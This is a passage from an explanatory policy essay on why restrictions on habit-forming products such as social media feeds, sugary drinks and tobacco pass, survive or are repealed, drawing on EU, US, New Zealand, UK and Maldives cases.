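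On 6 November the Commission added a finding about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed keeps showing similar videos about subjects such as weight loss or sadness. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms any of these findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By mid-November it had not announced a final decision on any of them.

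Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for the Meta finding is contestable and that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic. A company could argue that a duty to reduce risks doesn't require it to remove infinite scroll. Two proposals would make the duty more explicit, though neither is law. The Commission proposed one of them, the EU KIDS Act, in September. It would restrict infinite scroll, some reward mechanisms and night-time notifications for minors, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026). The largest platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children, and regulators would no longer have to prove that they are unsafe.

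The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would also cover adults. Companies would have to let users switch off any feature that is designed, or could reasonably be expected, to encourage compulsive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The proposal would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s and let every player disable them.

Defining features by their purpose or likely effect makes the rule harder to avoid than a list would, but it also gives companies more to dispute in court. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its digital rules. That might cover something like Valve's preview. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the Commission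 could investigate the most widespread breaches itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Enforcement would therefore not depend on a regulator as small as Belgium's.

The off switch is the mildest part of the proposal, because adults who enjoy infinite scroll can leave it on. The switch could work as a commitment device, like the app limits that most participants in Allcott and colleagues' study chose to set. But if people can turn infinite scroll back on in a second, the switch will probably fail for the same reason the Commission says TikTok's reminders do.

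### When the feature is what people enjoy

A design rule is milder than a ban to the extent that people still like the product without the feature. British soft drink consumers lost little because a sweetener could replace most of the taste of sugar. But removing random packs from a football video game is close to banning it for someone who buys the game mainly for the thrill of opening them.

Janet Chung-Hall and colleagues followed Canadian smokers as the country banned menthol cigarettes between 2016 and 2018. Among those who had smoked menthols, 59% switched to ordinary cigarettes, about 22% quit and about 20% still found menthols, mostly on First Nations reserves. So for most of them the rule was milder than a ban on all cigarettes, but it also left them smoking. It did the most good for those who quit because they liked cigarettes much less without menthol.

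Users can also make this kind of rule politically difficult. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, when menthols made up over a third of the American cigarette market. The Biden administration put off a decision in 2024, an election year, and the Trump administration withdrew the plan in January 2025. The proposal met neither half of the political condition, since users would have noticed the change and companies would have lost a large part of their business by complying.

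With social media, the answer seems to vary by platform. In an experiment from late September to late December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some adult American users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than those who kept the usual feed. Both platforms evidently kept most of their appeal, probably because people still wanted to see what their friends had posted. TikTok might lose far more, since its algorithm mostly shows users videos from strangers. EFF's claim that a design rule amounts to a ban is therefore much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, at least as Instagram worked in 2020.

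AB 1709 may have passed the California Senate with no votes against it because the users it affects are under 16 and can't vote. The political condition can't explain the result, since teenagers will notice if their feeds change and some platforms could lose a lot. The Commission's demand that Meta turn off infinite scroll by default would affect adults too, so it would better test whether voters accept a design rule that changes something they enjoy.

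## Why some restrictions are repealed

Voters who accept a restriction when it passes may turn against it later, and opponents get a new chance to remove it at every election and in every budget. To compare restrictions of different ages, we can count one as surviving if it outlasts the first election or budget in which its opponents could remove it. Prohibition and South Korea's gaming curfew survived by this low standard, although legislators eventually repealed them. The drink tax in Cook County, Illinois, and New Zealand's ban on selling cigarettes to the next generation did not.

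Public support for a restriction can rise or fall after it takes effect. People may find the rule less of a burden than they feared, as Irish smokers did with the ban on smoking in pubs. But support may fall if they notice the burden every week and see no benefit. Shoppers pay a drink tax at the till, while its main benefit is that some people don't develop diabetes years later, and nobody can tell whether they are one of those people.

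Support for a restriction can rise or fall after it takes effect because voters start with different expectations. Suppose one voter expects a rule to cost her 10 a month and bring benefits worth 5, so she opposes it. If the cost turns out to be 2, she changes her mind. Another voter has barely thought about the rule and expects it to cost him 1. He supports it until he finds he is paying 8. Opponents who exaggerate the costs beforehand may therefore help the rule later, provided it lasts long enough for people to learn the actual costs.

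### Three American drink taxes

In November 2014, 76% of voters in Berkeley, California, approved a tax of one cent per ounce on sugary drinks. According to FoodPrint's *Soda Taxes Are Finally Succeeding*, 40 other American cities and states had tried and failed to pass one. The law's stated purpose was to reduce disease, and a panel of experts advises the city on spending the revenue. A year later, sales of sugary drinks had fallen by 9.6% in Berkeley and risen by 6.9% in comparison cities, according to *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions*, a review of food taxes and subsidies. The tax would have expired after 2026, but Berkeley's voters made it permanent in 2024.

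Philadelphia's mayor, Jim Kenney, had promised free pre-school for every child and wanted a drink tax to pay for it. He hardly mentioned health. *Soda Taxes as a Legal and Social Movement* (Dana and Nadler 2018) reports that when someone asked about the tax's health benefits, he replied that there were "really serious health benefits in pre-K". The council halved his proposed rate to 1.5 cents per ounce and extended the tax to diet drinks. Taxing diet drinks makes little sense as a health measure but is a good way to raise money, so it was harder for the drinks industry to accuse the city of nannying people. The tax began in January 2017.

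Cook County, which includes Chicago, began taxing sugary and diet drinks on 2 August 2017. Its board voted to repeal the tax on 11 October, and shops stopped charging it on 1 December.

| | Berkeley | Philadelphia | Cook County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | Voters, with 76% in favour | The council, by 13 to 4 | The board, on its president's casting vote |
| Main purpose given | Less disease | Pre-school and public spaces | A budget gap, and later health |
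| Rate per ounce | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | 1 cent |
| Who paid it | Distributors | Distributors | Shoppers, at the till |
| Where the money went | Health and nutrition programmes | Mainly pre-school, community schools, parks and libraries | 27% to a county health fund, the rest to the general budget |

Campaign money doesn't explain the difference. In Philadelphia the drinks industry spent more than $10 million before the council vote and supporters spent $2.5 million, according to WHYY's *Pew poll shows majority of Philadelphians support soda tax*. Dana and Nadler give lower figures, but the industry still spent more than twice as much as its opponents and lost. In Cook County a group led by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent about $10 million defending the tax. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Chicago just repealed its brand new soda tax* (2017) says the two sides spent equally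 on advertising, while Madsen (2020), in *Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes*, says the industry outspent the supporters. Either way, the tax had far more money behind it than Philadelphia's did. Consumerist's *Chicago-Area Soda Tax Fails After Only A Few Months* (2017) reports that Bloomberg's advertisements made some residents more opposed to the tax.

Cross-border shopping also doesn't explain why Cook County repealed its drinks tax when Philadelphia kept one. In *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold* (2020), Powell and Leider compared shop sales in Cook County with those in St Louis, which had no tax, and found that sales of taxed drinks fell by about 26%. In *The Cook County, Illinois, Sweetened Beverage Tax* (2021), they put the fall at 21% after allowing for purchases outside the county, so roughly a fifth of the lost sales had moved across the border. Christina Roberto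 and colleagues found that sales within Philadelphia fell by 51%, or by 38% after allowing for purchases outside the city. About a quarter of Philadelphia's lost sales had therefore moved, which is at least as bad for local shops.

The soda taxes in Cook County and Philadelphia looked very different to shoppers. Illinois law stopped Cook County from taxing distributors, so shops added the tax at the till, where it came to 68 cents on a two-litre bottle. Some shops miscalculated it, and law firms filed at least a dozen class actions against retailers and fast food chains, according to BCLP's *Cook County retailers cheer repeal of soda tax*. One plaintiff said a shop had taxed unsweetened sparkling water. Philadelphia's rate was higher, but distributors paid the tax and shops could include it in the shelf price, so shoppers might blame the shop for the increase.

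County officials also justified the tax inconsistently, sometimes as a source of revenue and sometimes as a public health measure. *The Sweetened Beverage Tax in Cook County, Illinois* (Chriqui, Sansone and Powell, 2020) documents this using 321 documents and interviews with people who had been involved. The health argument had another weakness, because the tax cut purchases of low-calorie drinks by 33% but of high-calorie drinks by only 16.5%, according to household purchase records analyzed in *The Cook County Tax on Sweetened Beverages* (Lozano Rojas, Cawley and Frisvold, 2025). Philadelphia taxed diet drinks too, but Kenney had never claimed that his tax was about sugar.

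### How an unpopular tax lasted in Philadelphia

Support for Philadelphia's soda tax seems to have fallen after people began paying it. City & State PA's *New Pew study shows support for Philadelphia soda tax, Kenney* (2016) reports that 54% of residents supported the tax in 2016 and 42% opposed it. In early 2019, an industry poll of likely Democratic primary voters found 38% in favor and 59% against, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). That April, 62% of registered voters in another poll wanted to get rid of the tax, according to PoliticsPA. The size of the fall is uncertain because the polls sampled different groups and the industry paid for one of them.

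The tax's first electoral test came a month later, when Kenney faced two challengers in the Democratic primary who both opposed it. The industry had spent more than $600,000 in April attacking the tax and Kenney, but he won almost 67% of the vote, according to WHYY's *Beverage industry spent big on Quiñones-Sánchez, but soda tax still seems secure*. The polls suggest that many people disliked the tax and voted for him anyway because they cared more about other things, although his chief of staff said the people had spoken clearly about the tax.

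Philadelphia's drink tax funded public services, which created a concentrated interest in keeping it. Parents with free pre-school places, pre-school teachers, and neighbourhoods waiting for a new library roof had much more to lose from repeal than a shopper had to gain. Dana and Nadler expected something like this, arguing that the industry would find it much easier to get local drink taxes banned before the taxes began to pay for popular programmes.

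Cook County's sweetened beverage tax had no such defenders because its revenue went into the general budget, so nobody knew whose services would be cut if it was repealed. Repeal left a gap of about $200 million a year, and in *Statement from Cook County Board President Toni Preckwinkle on Sweetened Beverage Tax*, Preckwinkle told the board that it now had to find another way to balance the budget. Ten weeks was also too short for anyone to see a benefit, even though people were buying far fewer taxed drinks. After repeal, prices and sales returned to their earlier levels, and Lozano Rojas and colleagues found no sign that the tax had changed anyone's habits.

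Paarlberg, Mozaffarian and Micha (2017), in *Can U.S. local soda taxes continue to spread?*, name three conditions for passing a local drink tax: Democratic dominance, outside money for supporters, and a message suited to the process (health for a public vote, revenue for a council vote). Cook County met the first and third, and outside money had arrived at least by the time of the repeal fight, but the county still repealed its tax. So the conditions may explain why drink taxes pass but do little to explain which ones last.

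### Denmark's fat tax

In October 2011 Denmark introduced the world's first tax on saturated fat. The tax was 16 kroner, about $3, per kilogram of saturated fat in foods that contained more than 2.3% saturated fat. Butter is roughly half saturated fat, so the tax on a 250-gram pack was about 2 kroner.

*Improving food environments and tackling obesity* describes a study of 2,000 households whose purchases of butter, margarine and oils fell by 10% to 15% in the first nine months of Denmark's fat tax. Part of the fall occurred because people had filled their freezers before the tax began. *Fat taxation in India* notes that some Danes also bought the taxed foods in Sweden or Germany. Many already crossed the German border for cheap beer and sweets, so it is hard to say how many trips the tax caused.

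The tax was troublesome for companies because it covered fat used as an ingredient. An importer of biscuits, for example, had to account for the butter in them. Businesses complained about the cost of complying and warned of job losses in food production, and the press was largely hostile. In November 2012 parliament voted to abolish the tax from January 2013, 15 months after it took effect.

The parties that passed the fat tax probably gave it up because they had never really defended it as a health measure. A change of government can't explain the reversal, since parties on both the left and the right had voted for the tax. *Taxation of the fat content of foods for reducing their consumption*, a review for the Cochrane research network, explains that the government set the rate to help pay for lower taxes on work, and planned to track the revenue closely but not the effects on health. When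 the argument turned to jobs and paperwork, the tax's backers had no evidence that it had saved lives, and they could replace the revenue with a small rise in income tax.

In 2016, after Denmark had repealed its fat tax, Sinne Smed and colleagues estimated that the tax had cut Danes' intake of saturated fat by about 4% and would have prevented around 120 deaths a year. The figure for deaths depends on a model of how diet affects disease. Even if this evidence had been available in 2012, it might not have saved the tax, because few people would notice 120 fewer deaths a year in a country of 5.6 million.

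### Generational smoking bans

A generational smoking ban stops shops from selling tobacco to anyone born after a set date. The minimum age effectively rises by a year every year, until nobody can buy cigarettes legally. Current adult smokers can keep buying them for life.

In December 2022, New Zealand's Labour government passed the first national ban on selling tobacco to anyone born after a set date. It covered everyone born from 2009 onwards and was to begin in 2027. The same law would have affected every smoker in the country by removing nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes and cutting the number of shops selling them from about 6,000 to 600. National and Act, the main parties on the right, voted against the law. They won power with New Zealand First in late 2023 and repealed all three measures in early 2024, before any had taken effect.

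Voters therefore never found out whether the law was as bad as its opponents said, and its supporters had no grateful users or lower smoking figures to point to. Repeal would also bring the new government tax revenue, as the end of Prohibition had for the US government in 1933. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, said the extra tobacco tax would help pay for promised income tax cuts.

Tobacco still divides New Zealand's left from its right (Tukaki, 2026, *#election2026*). At a forum in August 2026 that National and New Zealand First declined to attend, Labour promised to restore the generational ban (Health Coalition Aotearoa, 2026, *Election 2026*). But the ban looks unlikely to return soon, because the three parties of the left won only 58 of 130 seats in the November election. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, concludes that they have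 no path to government, even with the support of the centrist Opportunity party. The governing parties won 65 seats, one short of a majority, and their talks with Opportunity will probably last into the new year (Oliver, 2026, *Kingmaker or spoiler?*).

The United Kingdom took up the idea as New Zealand was dropping it. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announced a ban in October 2023, but his bill lapsed when he called an election the next year. Labour won and introduced its own version, so the plan survived the change of government. The parties never fully agreed on it, since dozens of Conservative members of parliament voted against Sunak's bill. The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026, almost a thousand days after Sunak's announcement, according to *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (Nixon, 2026). Nixon runs the British and Irish business of the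 tobacco company Philip Morris International, but he still calls the Act a step forward.

The British ban begins on 1 January 2027 and covers anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024). The oldest people it covers will turn 18 on the day it starts, so no one who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose that right. Unlike New Zealand's law, it also doesn't cut nicotine levels or the number of shops selling tobacco. This may protect it from repeal as much as the parties' agreement does.

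The first real test of the UK's generational smoking ban will be the next general election, due by August 2029. The people it affects will then make up roughly 4% of adults, and few of them are likely to smoke. But unlike Australian teenagers barred from social media, they will never age out of the ban, and there will be more of them at every election.

In late 2024 the Maldives raised the duty on each cigarette from 3.50 to 8 rufiyaa, and it later outlawed smoking for people born from 2007 onwards. Its government has treated the two measures very differently. After the duty increase, the price of a pack rose to about 250 rufiyaa, or $16. Hameed (2026) reports in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn* that legal imports fell by 77.5% in 2025 as many smokers turned to smuggled brands. That implies the duty per cigarette raised about half as much revenue as before, although the rate had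 more than doubled. Importers may have stocked up in 2024, which would exaggerate the fall.

The ruling party lost local elections and a referendum in April 2026. Six days before a June by-election, which the party also lost, the home minister suggested lowering the duty. Parliament halved it on 1 July, with some opposition members in favour, but kept the generational ban. President Muizzu said he was "in no way" reversing course.

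So the government gave way on the duty, which cost most adult smokers money every day, and kept the ban, which didn't affect them. Elections may not fully explain this, because smuggling and lost revenue were sufficient reasons to cut the duty. The ban has survived, but young people don't necessarily obey it, since smuggled cigarettes and vapes are easy to find.

### Four possible reasons for survival

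Four things might have protected the restrictions that lasted: support from rival politicians, a stated use for any revenue, a phase-in that spared current users, and benefits that people could see before the next vote.

| | Rivals supported it | Named use for revenue | Spared current users | Visible benefit before the first test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Broadly | Yes | No | Some, from local programmes | Kept |
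| Philadelphia | No | Yes | No | Yes, pre-school places | Kept |
| Cook County | No | Mostly not | No | No | Repealed |
| Denmark's fat tax | Yes | No | No | No | Repealed |
| New Zealand's tobacco law | No | Not a tax | Only in part | No | Repealed |
| The UK's generational ban | Largely | Not a tax | Yes | Unlikely | Not yet tested |

Denmark's rule was repealed despite support from rivals, while Philadelphia's tax survived without it, as both challengers opposed the tax and lost. Such support probably matters most when a rule is new or hasn't started, because it has no beneficiaries to defend it. Israel began taxing sweet drinks in January 2022, and a new government that included strong opponents of the tax repealed it the following year. *Israel's repeal of a sweet beverages tax harms public health* (Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and Yang, 2023) criticises the decision.

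A tax can last without a named use for its revenue. Dana and Nadler list sales taxes on soft drinks that Texas introduced in 1961 and Indiana in 1963, and both were still in force when they wrote. Revenue from most such state taxes goes into general funds, and shoppers pay the taxes at the till, as they did in Cook County. But the rates in Texas and Indiana were only about 5% or 6%, while Cook County's tax raised the price of the average taxed drink by about a third. A tax probably needs defenders only if it is large.

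Many restrictions have lasted without sparing current users. Irish smokers had to go outside from the first day of the pub smoking ban, and everyone who bought soft drinks in Philadelphia faced the tax from the start. New Zealand's law is a poor test of whether sparing current users helps a restriction last, because its generational ban spared existing smokers but its other provisions did not.

A restriction may survive without visible benefits if few people notice its drawbacks. Britain's levy on sugary drinks survived the December 2019 election before there was good evidence that it had improved health. Its drawbacks were also hard to see, because most companies had changed their recipes to avoid it.

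The cases suggest that a restriction lasts when people would notice what they lost if it were repealed, or when voters notice little burden from the rule itself. Washington State's 2010 tax on soft drinks is an exception. The state collected it from distributors, and shelf prices rose by only 6%, about the same as the sales taxes that have lasted for decades in Texas and Indiana, but voters repealed it after five months.

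The drinks industry had sponsored a ballot measure there, so people could vote on the tax by itself. Philadelphia's voters never had that choice, but polls from 2019 suggest they would have repealed their tax too.

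## Courts, levels of government and enforcement

Washington State's voters could repeal their soft drink tax themselves because the state lets citizens put laws on the ballot. More often, a few institutions decide whether a restriction stands. A veto point is a body that can stop a restriction even when the majority wants it, such as a court, the second chamber of a parliament, or a state legislature that can overrule its cities.

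The political scientist Ellen Immergut used the idea in 1990 to explain why doctors had more success against national health insurance in Switzerland than in Sweden. Doctors in both countries disliked the plans, but Swiss opponents could force a referendum, while a Swedish government with a majority in parliament could go ahead.

If a bill must pass five bodies, and each independently has an 80% chance of approving it, the bill has only a 33% chance of becoming law. But having many institutions also gives campaigners more places to try. If each of 50 state attorneys general independently has a 5% chance of suing an industry, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

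In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children from harms such as compulsive use. The House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended, so the bill died. Two years later, state attorneys general got some of the same protections from one company by suing it.

### The states against the tobacco companies

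American smokers began suing tobacco companies in the 1950s and almost always lost, largely because juries thought the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. The companies relied on this argument while denying that smoking was dangerous. After the surgeon general linked smoking to cancer in 1964, a public relations firm suggested that the companies mail his report to every American, so that adults would accept the risk as their own. Kersh and Morone report that the tobacco executives angrily refused.

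In 1994 Mississippi tried a different claim, suing tobacco companies for the money it had spent treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was much weaker against a state seeking to recover its own spending. Most other states soon brought suits of their own.

Internal documents weakened the tobacco companies' position. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on leaked papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, whose chief lawyer had written in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the industry to hand over millions more pages.

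Four states settled separately with the tobacco companies in 1997 and 1998 for about $40 billion. The other 46 signed a joint agreement in November 1998 worth about $206 billion over 25 years. Kersh and Morone put the total at $246 billion. The companies agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters and to close the Tobacco Institute. They also raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once, which worked like a tax that no legislature had voted for. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, though many states also raised cigarette taxes in those years.

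Courts have sometimes blocked restrictions. When the US Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco as a drug, the industry sued. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for the industry by five votes to four, holding that Congress had not given the agency the power to regulate tobacco. Congress gave it that power in 2009.

Critics of the settlement say it made the states dependent on cigarette sales. The joint agreement ties each year's payment to the number of cigarettes the companies ship, so a 10% fall in shipments cuts the payment by 9.8%, before an adjustment for inflation. Some states borrowed against future payments, which gave them another reason to worry about falling sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of attorneys general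 who had recently fought the company asked the court to reduce the bond.

Still, the states kept discouraging smoking. They raised cigarette taxes many times after 1998, and the share of adults who smoke fell from about 24% that year to under 12% by 2022. The criticism is more convincing about how they used the money, since most spent only a few percent of it on preventing smoking.

Legislatures can also bar this kind of claim. In 2004, the House passed a bill to forbid lawsuits against the food industry over obesity. The Senate did not pass it, but about half of the states passed similar laws.

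### Meta and other platforms on trial

A 1996 federal law, usually called Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. People suing social media companies therefore blame the platforms' design, such as endless feeds and notifications, and say the companies hid the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) describes the first big verdict as possibly weakening that legal protection.

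On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found in favor of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, jurors decided that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

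Cases brought by governments have cost Meta far more:

| Who sued | Main claim | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman in Los Angeles | Negligent design and failure to warn | $6 million | The judge upheld the verdict, and Meta appealed in July |
| New Mexico | Meta harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about sexual exploitation | $942 million | Meta said in August that it would appeal |
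| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | Schools had to pay for the harm to pupils | $27 million from four companies | Settled in May, before trial |
| 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories | Harmful design, deception and collecting young children's data | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion from Meta | Settled in August, during the trial |

New Mexico's total combines a jury's $375 million with $567 million that a judge added in August, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The judge also ordered Meta to change its platforms. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the changes include a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s and restrictions on AI chatbots.

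The Kentucky schools' case may matter more than its size suggests. Legal Examiner reports that more than 1,300 school districts are making similar claims. If each got $27 million, the total would be about $35 billion, twice what Meta agreed to pay the states. But the companies are not obliged to pay the other districts that much, or to pay them at all.

The states' suit began much as the tobacco suits did, following 2021 reports in The Wall Street Journal about Meta's own research. Jurors heard from two whistleblowers before the trial ended, according to Daily Journal. The states had sought about $200 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion over ten years. The average annual payment is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Ortutay's *Meta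 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

The new rules in Meta's $17 billion settlement will probably matter more than the money. Facebook and Instagram must limit under-18s to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Tying the stricter limits to rivals' acceptance makes sense if social media is a collective trap, because a teenager blocked from Instagram at midnight can otherwise go to TikTok.

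A judge approved the deal on the day the states announced it, so the limits became binding without a vote in any legislature. Voters had some influence, since most states elect their attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that most of the obligations last ten years and that an independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Australia's regulator has had far less access to the platforms' systems than this auditor will have. But the limits apply only to users whom Meta identifies as under 18, and the judge worried about ways around the parental controls.

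The settlement also covers only one company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the campaigner Sacha Haworth argues that only Congress can make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform. Other lawsuits may extend the protections a little. A second trial over teenagers' mental health began in Los Angeles in the autumn, and by early November Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google had settled, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. States have also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

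The comparison with tobacco is weaker on the science. By the 1990s nobody could seriously dispute that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the known associations between social media use and teenagers' mental health are small. A jury can still reasonably find that a platform harmed a particular girl, or that a company lied about what it knew, but neither finding shows how much a two-hour limit would help the average teenager.

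### New York's limit on large sodas

In September 2012 New York City's Board of Health banned restaurants, cinemas and stadiums from selling sugary drinks in cups of more than 16 fluid ounces, or about half a litre. Customers could still buy two cups. Mayor Michael Bloomberg, who had proposed the limit, appointed the board's members.

Judge Milton Tingling blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect. *Reconsidering the Politics of Public Health* (Chokshi and Stine, 2013) quotes him as writing that the board's reading of its powers would create "an administrative Leviathan". New York's highest court agreed in 2014, by four votes to two, that the board had exceeded its authority. It held that weighing health against personal choice and business interests was a job for the elected city council.

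Chokshi and Stine suggest that health officials could calm such fears by naming measures that would go too far, such as banning large sodas from supermarkets. This might help with public opinion, but it wouldn't have won the case, because the court objected to who had made the rule.

The same court had used this reasoning in 1987 to strike down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking. Two years later the New York legislature passed a smoking law itself. New York City's council could have passed a limit on large sodas but never did. In a New York Times poll in August 2012, 60% of New Yorkers called the soda limit a bad idea, so the court probably stopped a rule that most residents didn't want.

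### Violent games and recommendation feeds

A ruling that a restriction violates free speech is harder to overcome, because a legislature can't get around it by passing the same rule itself. In 2005, California passed a law to fine shops up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent video games to under-18s. The children affected couldn't vote, but the games industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

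Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion treated video games as speech, like books and films. California therefore had to show that it was solving a serious problem and restricting no more speech than necessary. The studies it cited linked violent games to aggression but didn't show that the games caused it, and the measured effects were small, about the same as those of cartoons. The law didn't restrict cartoons, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child a violent game.

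A recommendation feed is a less obvious case, because a rule can limit how a platform chooses videos without banning any of them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in speech when it chooses which posts to show by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do, such as how long they watch. Critics of addictive design mostly object to feeds of that kind.

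In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the main part of California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. It reasoned that some personalised feeds may be speech and others not, so the companies couldn't defeat the whole rule at once. It blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default, because that rule singled out particular content. Meta agreed to hide like counts in its settlement a year later, so a lawsuit can sometimes obtain a limit that courts have stopped a legislature from imposing.

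Companies also take a risk when they call their feeds speech. In 2024 another appeals court ruled in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only what other people post, didn't protect the company. Under these rulings, governments can regulate how a feed keeps people watching much more freely than what it shows them.

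### Soda taxes that California's cities may not pass

Pre-emption is when a higher level of government forbids lower levels from making their own rules. It suits an industry because one vote in a state legislature can replace hundreds of local fights. After New York City adopted its soda limit, Mississippi passed a law known as the "Anti-Bloomberg Bill" to stop its towns from regulating food and drink.

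California's legislature was much less friendly to the drinks industry. By 2018, Berkeley, San Francisco, Oakland and Albany taxed sugary drinks, and other cities were considering similar taxes. The industry paid to collect signatures for a ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for every new local tax, whatever its purpose.

In 2014, 56% of San Francisco voters supported a soda tax, but it failed because a tax set aside for particular programmes needed two thirds of the vote. In 2016 the city proposed a soda tax with no fixed purpose, which needed only a simple majority. It passed with 62%, which would also have fallen short of two thirds.

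Mayors and public sector unions feared that the industry's measure would cost them revenue for police, fire and other services. The industry offered to withdraw it if the legislature banned new local soda taxes until 2031. State law allowed a withdrawal only until 28 June, and on that day the legislature passed the ban and Governor Jerry Brown signed it. The four existing taxes stayed in place. Many legislators resented the deal, but the industry won by threatening revenue that local governments valued far more than soda taxes.

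Under California's ban on local soda taxes, a city that successfully claimed a constitutional right to tax soda would lose its sales tax revenue. A state appeals court weakened the ban by striking down this penalty in 2023, and Santa Cruz voters approved a soda tax the following year. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would similarly override state laws on chatbots.

### A law against TikTok that nobody enforced

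In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. The House approved the package containing the law by 360 votes to 58, and the Senate by 79 to 18. If ByteDance didn't sell, companies such as Apple and Google could be fined up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach the app. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion.

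Supporters of the law said that China might use TikTok to collect Americans' data or to influence what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, relying on the concern about data. The law didn't limit infinite scroll or the time teenagers spent on the app, and an American buyer could have kept every feature. Some members of Congress also disliked what TikTok did to children, but their votes don't show that a majority would restrict an app for being habit-forming.

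Calls from TikTok's users did little to stop the law from passing. In March 2024 the company used its app to urge them to call their representatives, and so many did that some offices switched off their phones. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Several members said the calls, some from children, had shown how much influence the company had.

Users may have mattered more once the law was in force. Donald Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he joined it during the 2024 campaign and later credited it with helping him win young voters. On his first day back in office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept renewing the order. Congress had allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. A group of mostly American investors took control of the US business in January 2026, and ByteDance kept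 just under 20%.

It is hard to say how much users contributed to the delay. Support for a ban had fallen from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center, so Trump risked little by delaying it. But a large Republican donor also had a stake in ByteDance, and TikTok was useful in trade talks with China. Users probably influenced Trump, who wanted to keep their votes, more than they had influenced Congress by calling.

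Veto points help explain why tobacco companies accepted limits in court that Congress had failed to pass, and why California cities stopped adopting soda taxes, but not why the TikTok law went unenforced for a year after both houses of Congress, a president and the Supreme Court had approved it. No one was likely to sue to make Trump enforce it, since TikTok's users, ByteDance and the app stores all wanted the app to stay.

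## AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot offered or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The app Replika sells a customisable friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people chat with invented or famous characters. People also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. American states have acted much faster on AI companions than they did on social media, but nearly all of their stricter rules apply only to children.

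### Who uses them

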